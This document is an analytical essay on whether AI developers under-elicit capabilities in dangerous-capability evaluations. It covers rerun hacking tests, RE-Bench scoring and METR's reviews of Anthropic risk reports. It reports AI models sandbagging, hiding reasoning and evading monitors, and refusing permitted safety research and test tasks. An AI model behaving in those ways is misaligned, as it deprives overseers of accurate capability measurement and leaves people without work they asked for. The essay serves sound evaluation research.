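Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, reran the tests. Meta's prompt had given the model a whole source file and asked for a single answer in a fixed format, with no reasoning. The model couldn't run the program or try again after a near miss, as a human researcher would. Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold called Naptime, which let the model write out its reasoning and gave it a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check on whether the attack worked. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. They also ran Meta's original prompt to check that they could reproduce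 the low scores.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The often-quoted jump from 5% to 100% reflects both the new scaffold and extra attempts, but most of the gain came from the scaffold. With Meta's prompt, models earned only half points even with 20 attempts, so none fully solved any test. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 on the first attempt.

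The weaker models gained much less. Glazunov and Brand think these models had trouble using several tools in sequence. The prompt also didn't tell the models that they had to exploit a flaw, because Meta's prompt hadn't. Adding one sentence that said this raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

This is good evidence of under-elicitation, because the tasks and marking stayed the same and the rerun first reproduced the low result. A second group of tests, on more advanced memory flaws, is harder to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo went from 0.16 in Meta's paper to 0.76 with Naptime and 20 attempts. But Glazunov and Brand also added a tool that detects memory errors, which doubled the single-attempt score on Meta's prompt to 0.32. They then found that some programs had an unintended shortcut, since almost any odd character would crash them. With the detector in place and the shortcut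 removed, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 in 20 attempts with Meta's prompt and 0.55 with Naptime. The scaffold still helped a lot, but less than the first comparison suggested.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, cites the case in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* as an example of "extremely poor elicitation" by Meta. That fairly describes the setup, but the model that went from 5% to 100% was OpenAI's. Glazunov and Brand published no results for Meta's Llama models, and since GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly improved, one can't assume that Llama 3 would have. Bhatt and colleagues had also said they wanted to demonstrate the tests, not evaluate the field comprehensively, and they didn't tie the scores to any capability threshold.

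Meta's conclusion about real attacks was probably right at the time, but its test couldn't have shown this. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought that such tools would need substantial progress to matter in a security researcher's daily work, because real software isn't guaranteed to contain a flaw. Leaving out tools is especially hard to defend for a company that publishes its models' weights, since anyone can connect such a model to a debugger. In the next version of the benchmark, Meta listed the missing tools and reasoning as a limitation but kept the same method.

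### Google's AI research score

The 2025 cases mostly concern RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning research tasks. One task is to speed up a training program without changing the model it produces. Another is to build a language model without using division or exponentiation, which rules out the standard designs. An agent scores 0 if it does no better than the starting solution it received and 1 if it matches an expert's solution, and it can score above 1.

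Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives an average of 0.73 on five of the tasks. Google left out the other two because they need internet access. According to Stein-Perlman, the card originally gave about 0.15. In an update of 9 May, Google says it corrected the result after recalculating it "using METR's methodology". The card still puts the model's average at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance, which fits the old figure.

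Under METR's method, the agent gets a fixed total time, splits it into several runs and keeps the best. Google later specified 32 hours per task, split into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Keeping the best run can raise a score greatly without any change in the model's behaviour. Suppose, using numbers invented to match Google's, that an agent scores 0.75 in one run out of five and zero in the rest. Its average is 0.15. If it makes 16 runs and keeps the best, its expected score is 0.75 × (1 − 0.8^16), or about 0.73. Rescoring alone could therefore account for the whole difference, and nothing in the card suggests that Google had improved its elicitation in between.

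The average score describes what a user gets from a single run, but a company that wants to speed up its own AI research can run the agent many times and use the best result, if it can tell which is best. METR's joelbkr points out in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that this is possible on most RE-Bench tasks, because the agent sees its score while it works. The higher score is therefore more relevant here. Thirty-two hours is generous compared with the eight that METR's human experts had, but joelbkr argues that comparing by cost instead of hours would probably favour the AI even more.

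The correction left the card inconsistent. Google still described the model as "far from matching human performance" on RE-Bench, and used its poor median run to argue that it was unlikely to accelerate AI research much. That argument is weak if researchers can discard the median run. In June 2025 Google instead reported that the model's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions. It explained that it had set its alert threshold above human performance because the tasks are short and need little background knowledge. The model was still below the threshold, but Google didn't publish the threshold's value, so readers can't tell how close the model came or whether Google had fixed the threshold before the rescoring.

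Google's conclusion itself looks sound. According to tdko, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, METR later measured a June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at a time horizon of 39 minutes, compared with 90 minutes for OpenAI's o3. A model that fails half the time on 39-minute tasks is a long way from automating AI research.

### The gap between Anthropic and METR

Anthropic ran four RE-Bench tasks for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card in early 2025, and the model averaged 0.24. The previous model, often called Sonnet 3.6, scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests, but METR had earlier got 0.51 from it on the same four tasks, according to Stein-Perlman. The two testers' scores for the older model differed by about ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. A reader of Anthropic's card would conclude that the new model was hardly better than the old one and that both were far below human experts.

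Anthropic had addressed the difference in advance in one sentence, writing that "owing to internal infrastructural differences" its scores were "not directly comparable to METR's reported scores", and that it hoped to reduce the differences in a future release. It didn't give METR's number or describe the differences. Stein-Perlman assumes Anthropic's elicitation was worse but accepts that there might be a good reason, and asks only that Anthropic explain.

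The Google case suggests another explanation, a difference in scoring. METR's standard method keeps the best of several runs, while Anthropic reported an average. If METR's 0.51 was a best-of-several score, as its usual practice implies, this difference might explain much or all of the gap. Google's score rose nearly fivefold when it switched to METR's method, and the gap here is only a factor of 2.4. Anthropic also describes its tasks as a "modified subset", without giving the modifications or the time limits. Someone would have to score both sets of runs the same way to find out how much of the gap comes from elicitation.

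Anthropic's card suggests that the team put some effort into elicitation. It mentions tools, prompts that testers revised after studying failures, self-reflection techniques and an external memory. This doesn't prove that the elicitation was good, but it makes a comparison with Meta's single prompt misleading.

Such a gap is easy to misread, as an older example shows. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model's scores with those OpenAI had published for GPT-4 a year earlier. Anthropic noted that Microsoft researchers had reported higher scores for GPT-4, perhaps because of better prompts. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, looked at the Microsoft team's code and found no special prompting. The team had tested a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks used to test both models.

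Anthropic's decision didn't depend on the RE-Bench score, whatever explains the gap. The company's threshold concerned whether the model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic considered it enough to show that the model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. METR's own measurements support that conclusion. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at around 50 minutes.

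### One attempt or several

Stein-Perlman also criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for giving models only one attempt at AI research tasks, since people doing real work can often try several times and pick the best output. This criticism matters more than the RE-Bench gap because Anthropic based its conclusion on a test scored on single attempts.

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 42 problems from SWE-bench Verified that would each take a software engineer more than an hour. The model solved an average of 9.65 of them, or 23%, against a threshold of 50%. Under the ten-attempt rule that Anthropic had dropped a few months earlier, the score could have been anywhere from 23%, if the model always solved the same problems, to 93%, if all the problems were equally hard and the attempts independent. The old rule might have put the model over the threshold. Anthropic had made 20 attempts, so it already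 had the data to calculate the ten-attempt score.

The higher score wasn't necessarily the right one for Anthropic to use, because its threshold was for a model that could "reliably" do most such tasks, and one success in ten attempts doesn't show that. Picking the best attempt is also harder on these tasks than on RE-Bench, because hidden tests determine whether a repair works. METR's time horizon is also based on single attempts, so it supports Anthropic's claim about reliable performance but doesn't show how the model would have done under the older rule. If Anthropic had published both figures, readers could have judged for themselves.

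Another test in the same card came closer to its threshold. The model had to write a program that finds near-duplicate entries in a file, and Anthropic's threshold was a good result in 20% of trials. The model succeeded in 4 of 30, two short of the threshold, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 31%. A slightly better prompt might have made the difference. But the model's median result was only a little better than the score for returning the file unchanged, so it hadn't mastered the task.

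### A stricter test of significance

A company's analysis can also make reported results too low. After releasing GPT-4, OpenAI studied whether the model would help people plan a biological attack. The study divided the work into five stages, from coming up with an idea to releasing the agent, and compared experts and students with and without the model. According to Chan, access to GPT-4 improved the experts' performance at all five stages and the students' at three.

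OpenAI reported no statistically significant effect. It had treated the stages as five separate tests and applied a correction that made the threshold for significance five times stricter. Researchers use such corrections when they test many unrelated hypotheses, because one is likely to appear significant by chance. Chan argues that OpenAI had only one hypothesis (that the model helps with the whole task) and that the combined effect was significant for people with some expertise.

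Chan's argument is convincing for a study meant to detect danger. The correction lowers the usual 5% significance threshold to 1%. Five improvements that would each arise by chance 3% of the time would then all count as insignificant, although together they are much stronger evidence than one alone. But a statistically significant improvement in written plans may still be too small to matter. Better prompts or tools would not have fixed the problem here, because it was in the statistics.

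OpenAI made the opposite kind of choice when it wanted a high score. At GPT-4o's launch, it reported that the model scored 88.7% on a general knowledge test with step-by-step prompting, and compared this with rivals' scores obtained without such prompting. With the rivals' method, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The difference is small, and OpenAI disclosed its prompting method in a caption, but not that the other models were tested without it. Different people probably made the two decisions, but we would expect this pattern if companies try harder to bring out a model's abilities when doing so helps sell the product.

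### Budgets for newer models

In 2026 METR staff made a broader criticism, that many published scores are too low because the agents stop early or run out of budget. Their examples are public benchmarks rather than particular system cards. joelbkr gives three:

- On PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours on one specialised chip to train a small model further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and some of OpenAI's GPT-5 coding models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher.
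- On PaperBench, which OpenAI created, agents try to reproduce recent research papers. In the original study, human experts scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long.
- On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, a person would need a few hours for each task, worth hundreds of dollars. Agents spend a few dollars at most.

The first example comes closest to a correctable fault, because a scaffold could tell the agent to continue until its time is up. The limit on PaperBench was reasonable when OpenAI published the benchmark in April 2025, since the best models then stopped improving after a few hours. It became a problem only when newer models could benefit from more time. A developer that keeps the same settings across models so that scores stay comparable can therefore begin to under-elicit.

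These are predictions, though, and joelbkr didn't rerun the three benchmarks. The evidence behind them comes from RE-Bench, where METR staff expected scores to level off with more attempts, but the scores kept rising. AISI's experiments with larger budgets suggest the same for hacking. joelbkr adds that METR doesn't yet know which kinds of tasks stop benefiting from more tokens.

RE-Bench has become much less useful for showing that a model lacks an ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which converts METR's published logs into simple successes and failures, puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 97% and the earlier Opus 4.5 at 62%. Opus 4.6's score already shows that it is good at these tasks, without better elicitation. For a model like that, the dispute is whether success on short research problems means that it can automate a researcher's job.

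One outsider claimed a larger discrepancy in a comment on Stein-Perlman's analysis. The commenter wrote that Claude Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown software flaws, that they were now reporting these flaws, and that anyone who couldn't get the model to do this lacked skill. The comment gives no details of the setup or the flaws, so it is weak evidence. But it compares what the developer's testers got out of a model with what a determined user did, which is the comparison that matters most for safety.

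### Scores without a stated limit

A low score affects a decision only if a higher one would have changed it. Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that companies seldom say what score would have done so. OpenAI reported that o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of its four biology tests and scored close to the maximum on the fourth. OpenAI still judged the model below its "High" threshold, without explaining what result would have changed that judgment. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's Deep Research system solved 70% of the professional-level capture-the-flag tasks without internet access. OpenAI concluded that its models didn't succeed "sufficiently", but didn't say what success rate would have been sufficient.

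In such cases, an outsider who got a higher score couldn't show that the company had made the wrong decision. If an outsider reran the professional tasks with a better scaffold and the model solved 85%, that would show that OpenAI had under-elicited the model, but OpenAI could reply that 85% isn't sufficient either.

A published threshold can also be impossible to reach. Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped people write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and considered a fivefold improvement a sign of significant additional risk. One group of participants scored 24% without the model, so a fivefold improvement would have required an impossible score of 120%. Anthropic also had a second limit, which treated an improvement of up to 2.8 times as acceptable. That limit corresponded to a score of 67%, which was possible to reach. The group with the model scored 50%, but had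 received no particular advice on how to use the tools, so a trained group might have come closer to the limit.

High thresholds have a reasonable defence. Another commenter on the analysis argued that tests don't require a model to remember things over long periods or learn from experience, as real work does, so a model can beat experts on a test and still be of limited use. That would make under-elicitation less important. Google relied on a similar argument when it set its RE-Bench threshold above human performance. The argument works best if the company publishes the threshold before it sees the score, because otherwise the company can use the argument to explain away any result.

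### Which faults would have changed a decision?

| Case | Main reason for the low result | Would a decision have changed? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo on Meta's buffer overflow tests | No tools and no room to reason | No sign of it, since Meta tied no threshold to the score |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench | Average run instead of best run | No, according to Google, though it didn't publish the threshold |
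| Claude 3.7 Sonnet on RE-Bench | Unclear; scoring may explain much of it | No, because Anthropic relied on another test |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified | Single-attempt scoring | Possibly, under Anthropic's earlier rule |
| GPT-4 and biological attacks | Overly strict statistics | Not the release, which had already happened |
| PostTrainBench, PaperBench and WeirdML | Small budgets or early stopping | No decision depended on them |

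None of these low results clearly came from refusals that testers failed to correct. In Meta's tests, one version of Code Llama refused 70% of harmless security questions that sounded suspicious, yet it was among the best at exploiting flaws. Refusals therefore probably don't explain the low scores there. The clearest example of their effect is still OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, where whether a biology score reached the threshold depended on how refusals were counted. OpenAI applied its stronger safeguards anyway.

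Meta's case has the strongest evidence of bad elicitation but had the least to do with a release decision. Where a score did support a decision, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, the dispute is about how to count attempts the developer had already made. These cases show that published scores can be far below what a model can do, but not that any company released a model it should have held back.

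These examples also can't show how common the problem is. Stein-Perlman calls the examples of bad elicitation "cherry-picked", and outsiders could examine most of them only because the benchmarks were public. Many of the tests that matter most for dangerous capabilities are private. Anthropic developed its hacking challenges with outside partners, and the virology test that several companies used was not public when Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Outsiders could not have rerun these tests to check whether a company had tested its model badly.

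## What did reviewers with confidential access conclude?

A few outside reviewers have seen private tests, internal documents and unreleased models. Most of what they have published comes from METR, which reviewed Anthropic's claims about catastrophic risk in October 2025 and in March, May and October 2026. Each time METR agreed that the risk was low, but it became more critical of Anthropic's evidence. In May 2026 it called the evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion for other reasons.

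### What the reviewers receive

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft of its report and a draft critique by an internal team. It also shared sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour and its evidence that Claude Opus 4 had not reached the next autonomy threshold. METR could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and on calls.

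METR also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR needed to make. Several concerned elicitation. METR asked whether Anthropic had trained the model in any way that would silently reduce its autonomy or its skill at AI research, whether METR's access was good enough to match the best performance Anthropic had seen internally, and whether the model had abilities that appeared only with tools, settings or elicitation methods unknown to METR.

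METR could not publish the answers. To check them, it asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published its review. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist.

METR's follow-up questions did uncover an apparently unintentional mistake. Anthropic had first said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. This matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out.

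METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, but AI companies give it access to models and free tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering.

### October 2025: Claude Opus 4

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that help bring about a later catastrophe, such as by hiding flaws in code or corrupting future models' training data. One of the report's main arguments was that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work.

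METR agreed with the conclusion and found the evidence reasonably complete. It had two objections about elicitation, both of which it rated minor.

One was that Anthropic had published no results from very expensive scaffolds, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts. Voting can make a model much more reliable. For example, if a model choosing between two answers is right 55% of the time, and its errors are independent, the majority of 1,001 votes is right more than 99.9% of the time. METR thought such a scaffold might let Opus 4 do hour-long software tasks reliably, but that it would be impractical, and that this level of ability would still be far below what sabotage requires. The cost supports METR's view that the scaffold would be impractical. Even at $1 an attempt, 1,000 attempts would cost $1,000, while Anthropic's 2023 policy priced an hour of an expert's time at about $125.

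The other objection concerned sandbagging. Anthropic argued that training Opus 4 hard for reliable performance would have made it difficult for the model to hold back. METR replied that the training might have focused on short tasks, leaving the model free to underperform on long ones. Anthropic also argued that a scheming model would gain little by appearing weak, but METR disputed this because the model might be waiting for a better opportunity.

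METR's more serious objections were unrelated to elicitation. It thought the model might pursue harmful aims, or recognise a test and behave well because of it, without writing about this in its chain of thought. It also wanted to know how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage.

### March and May 2026: Claude Opus 4.6

The elicitation problems had become more serious by the time of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic again claimed that the risk was very low but not negligible, this time for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR again agreed. But one of METR's two main objections was that Anthropic had provided "very limited evidence upper-bounding the autonomous capabilities" of the model.

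The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none believed that better scaffolds and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But three had initially said this was likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

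METR criticized Anthropic's staff survey, which was also a substitute for elicitation. Anthropic asked staff to guess what three months of work on scaffolds and tools would achieve, when it could have had some engineers do a few weeks of that work and measured the result. METR recommended replacing the survey with a more rigorous way to rule out dangerous capabilities, and thought it was still feasible to design tests that could set an upper limit on what current models can do.

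METR also criticised the elicitation. Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4.6 could hide its reasoning or actions, but hadn't used strong methods such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and is rewarded for success. METR wanted the testers to push the model about as hard as its original training had. METR's own preliminary results suggested that the earlier Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring even with its written reasoning turned off.

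Two of Anthropic's tests show how hard such results are to interpret. In SHADE-Arena, the model tries to complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Anthropic gave it a fully hidden place to think and treated its score as an approximate upper bound. METR expected further training to raise the score, but Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower than reported. The second test examined whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it. Anthropic said that it had clearly under-elicited the model and had no confidence in the result.

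METR was more confident in its verdict because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. Public use is a kind of elicitation, since many people try to get the most out of the model. But it comes too late to inform the decision to release, and it can't help with a model that a company uses only internally.

The May review concerned a different claim about the same model. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR found that the report did not adequately support this. The survey was small, with coarse answer options and problematic framing, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer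 as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own evaluations indicated that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one of them. This is a reasonable way to judge the risk, but it reflects poorly on Anthropic's process, because the report hadn't shown that the conclusion was right, even though it probably was.

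Anthropic then proposed changes to the report, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the support inadequate in the updated version.

### October 2026: low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers more capable models, including Mythos 5. According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models (those with aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low".

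*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that "low" was the correct risk level, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

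A deeper review followed on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The dispute was now about whether the models were below that threshold.

The table separates METR's criticisms of elicitation from its other main criticisms.

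| Review | Criticism of elicitation | Other main criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | No very expensive scaffolds; too little evidence against sandbagging (both minor) | Unwritten reasoning; the model may recognise tests; unclear difficulty of sabotage |
| March 2026 | No fine-tuning or reinforcement learning in tests of hidden reasoning; one supposed upper bound that training might exceed | Small staff survey; the model may recognise tests |
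| May 2026 | None among the significant issues | Faulty survey; partial automation overlooked |
| October 2026 | None among the main criticisms | Weak evidence against misalignment; weak monitoring |

### Why the measurement of capability became decisive

Elicitation is just as important even though the last two rows don't mention it. If a model is judged safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous, the verdict is only as reliable as the measurement of its capabilities.

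Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a model has harmful aims that its developer has missed, the model is capable enough to act on them, and safeguards fail to stop it. With invented chances of 10%, 1% and 50%, the combined chance is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If better elicitation showed that the chance of sufficient capability was 20% instead of 1%, the combined chance would rise to 1%, even though the aims and safeguards hadn't changed.

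The situation is worse than this multiplication suggests, because a model with harmful aims may have a reason to score low, which would make capability tests least reliable in the case that worries the reviewers. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm undetected, but lists as a limitation of its analysis that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

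The blogger also notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated, so a high score no longer shows how much further the model could go. In October 2025, METR had already recommended finding ways to set an upper limit for models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. A year later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a post by METR staff (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), described the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure". The conclusion that a model poses low risk because its abilities are limited will therefore become harder to support with each generation of models, even if it remains true.

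### METR's tests of OpenAI's models

METR also evaluates models itself, so it does its own elicitation. It has published evaluations of OpenAI models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, most of them in partnership with the company.

These evaluations can also under-elicit capabilities. When METR tested o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it warned that it had used only simple scaffolds over a relatively short time, and that more elicitation would probably produce higher scores. An outside team with a few weeks of access is at a disadvantage to the developer's staff, who have worked with the model and its predecessors for much longer.

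In August 2025, METR tried to reduce that disadvantage with GPT-5 by asking OpenAI for written assurances, using the first version of the checklist it later used with Anthropic. If OpenAI knew of a tool or setting that made GPT-5 much more capable, a truthful answer would reveal it. METR measured the model's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk by automating AI research or surviving on its own.

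METR could publish only some of this. According to Sato, one of METR's authors, the published report left out specific details and wording from the checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato says that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions. Readers can't verify that, and the missing checklist wording matters because a small qualification can greatly weaken an assurance.

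For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR later tested models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise to assess the risk from AI agents working inside those companies. The companies let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought. They could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

### What government testers have said

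The British and American institutes have also tested models before release. In December 2024 they published the results of joint tests of OpenAI's o1, and warned that limited time and resources had restricted their findings. The version they received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but couldn't be sure that this brought out its full ability. Early access is the main advantage of such testers, but it can also cause under-elicitation, because an unfinished model may have faults that its developer fixes before release.

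Refusals are another obstacle. According to METR, Anthropic wrote in its report on Opus 4.6 that earlier Claude models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, and that these refusals were especially common in AISI's testing.

### Can reviewers be frank about a company that lets them in?

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too small and too closely tied to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges says that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

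The editorial terms give this objection some support:

| METR publication on Anthropic | What Anthropic could do | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 review | Review the text before publication | Nothing |
| March 2026 review | Redact passages or veto the whole review | METR reworded one minor point |
| October 2026 review | Redact passages or veto the whole review | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
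| November 2026 assessment of AI research | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because the reviewers know that a harsh review may not be published. In March 2026, Anthropic reduced that risk by letting METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if it never came out. METR also doesn't seem to have been afraid to offend Anthropic in the published reviews. It said in May that Anthropic's report didn't support its own conclusion, and pointed out that the company had miscounted a survey answer.

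Still, METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating every time. We would expect this if the risk was low, but also if reviewers felt free to criticise everything except the conclusion, and we can't tell which is true from the reviews alone.

Anthropic has responded to criticism partly by revising its work. During the first review, changes to the risk report helped reduce METR's list of significant issues from six to three. During the March review, a revised report resolved two more. Anthropic's larger response was *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access" and said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), says that the access covers six METR staff and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk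 analysis.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that other experts might interpret differently.

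Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that if evaluators publish only a high-level judgement, outsiders can hardly tell whether the investigation was any good. If they publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can identify the competent evaluators, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. For elicitation, that would mean publishing at least which scaffolds, budgets and training methods the reviewers saw or tried.

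## Can outsiders verify that a developer's elicitation was good?

Outsiders can show that a developer's elicitation was inadequate, but they can't prove that it was good. If a second team gets a much higher score from the same model, using methods and a budget the developer could have used, the developer's elicitation fell short. If the second team does no better, the model may have no further capability to find, or both teams may have missed some. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that an untried prompt might always bring out more.

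If a second team searches for dangerous abilities that the developer missed and finds none, that is some evidence that the developer's elicitation was good. The strength of the evidence depends on the second team's skill. Let *p* be the chance, before the search, that the developer missed a dangerous ability, and *d* the chance that the second team would find such an ability if it were there. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the developer missed something is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). If *p* is 30% and the second team would succeed four times out of five, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 8%. If the team would succeed only one time in five, the chance is still about 26%. A regulator therefore needs to know how good the second team is as well as what it found. The regulator should also assume a lower *d* if both teams used the same tools and techniques, since they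 would probably miss the same abilities.

Outsiders also need a fair comparison to refute a claim, as the dispute over Anthropic's and METR's RE-Bench scores showed. They need to use the same model version, the same scoring method and a comparable number of attempts.

### Rerunning the tests

Outsiders can check elicitation most directly by rerunning the developer's test, first with the developer's settings and then with better ones. The first run shows whether the developer reported its score correctly, and the second shows whether the model could have scored higher. Glazunov and Brand did both with Meta's hacking tests. Reruns are good at exposing missing tools and small budgets.

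Rerunning a developer's test is a poor way to find faults in its tasks or marking, because the rerun has the same faults. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined a popular test in which an agent serves customers of a fictional airline. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. In some, the official answer contradicted the policy the agent had to follow. Anyone who reran the test would have got the same low scores.

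After Kirgis and colleagues excluded those 25 tasks, the average score of 13 agents, measured as the share of tasks each got right five times out of five, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They call this under-elicitation, which stretches the term a little because the agents hadn't solved anything new. The two averages imply that the agents had consistently passed under 2% of the flawed tasks, so excluding those tasks raised the average. More work on prompts or scaffolds would not have been the right remedy.

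An outsider can rerun a hacking test for only a few thousand dollars in computation, but if the test is private, they have to get the tasks from the developer or the test's owner.

### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records the instructions a model received, what it wrote, the tools it used and what they returned. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes lessons from 6,390 transcripts of nine models, each of which attempted each of 71 hacking tasks ten times.

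A table of scores would not have revealed several problems with the models' behaviour. One model had refused to engage in about 30% of its attempts, typically by entering an apology into the tool meant for submitting answers. It used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, and the scoring software recorded the apologies as wrong answers. Other models gave up more gradually, producing progress summaries or requests for help instead of continuing. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the testers had set it to "high".

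Transcripts don't show how much higher the score would have been without the fault. AISI acknowledges that its data didn't show which problems would disappear with different prompts or a different scaffold. Transcripts also don't include techniques that nobody tried, so a reader has to know the field well enough to notice that one is missing.

Reading transcripts takes a lot of time. Many of AISI's ran to more than 10,000 words. If every transcript had been that long, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed over 4,000 hours to read them all. AISI's staff read a sample of failed attempts, then used keyword searches and a second language model to look for the same problems elsewhere. Kirgis and colleagues recommend such automated readers but want people to check a sample of their judgements. They acknowledge that having the best models read very long transcripts repeatedly can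 be too expensive, but argue that it usually costs less than running more tests.

### What five transcripts reveal

The Code requires a signatory to give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If a fraction *f* of runs failed for a spurious reason, such as a refusal or a crashed tool, the chance that five samples include at least one such run is 1 − (1 − *f*)^5.

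| Share of runs with a spurious failure | Chance of at least one in five samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (AISI's refusing model) | 83% | 9 |
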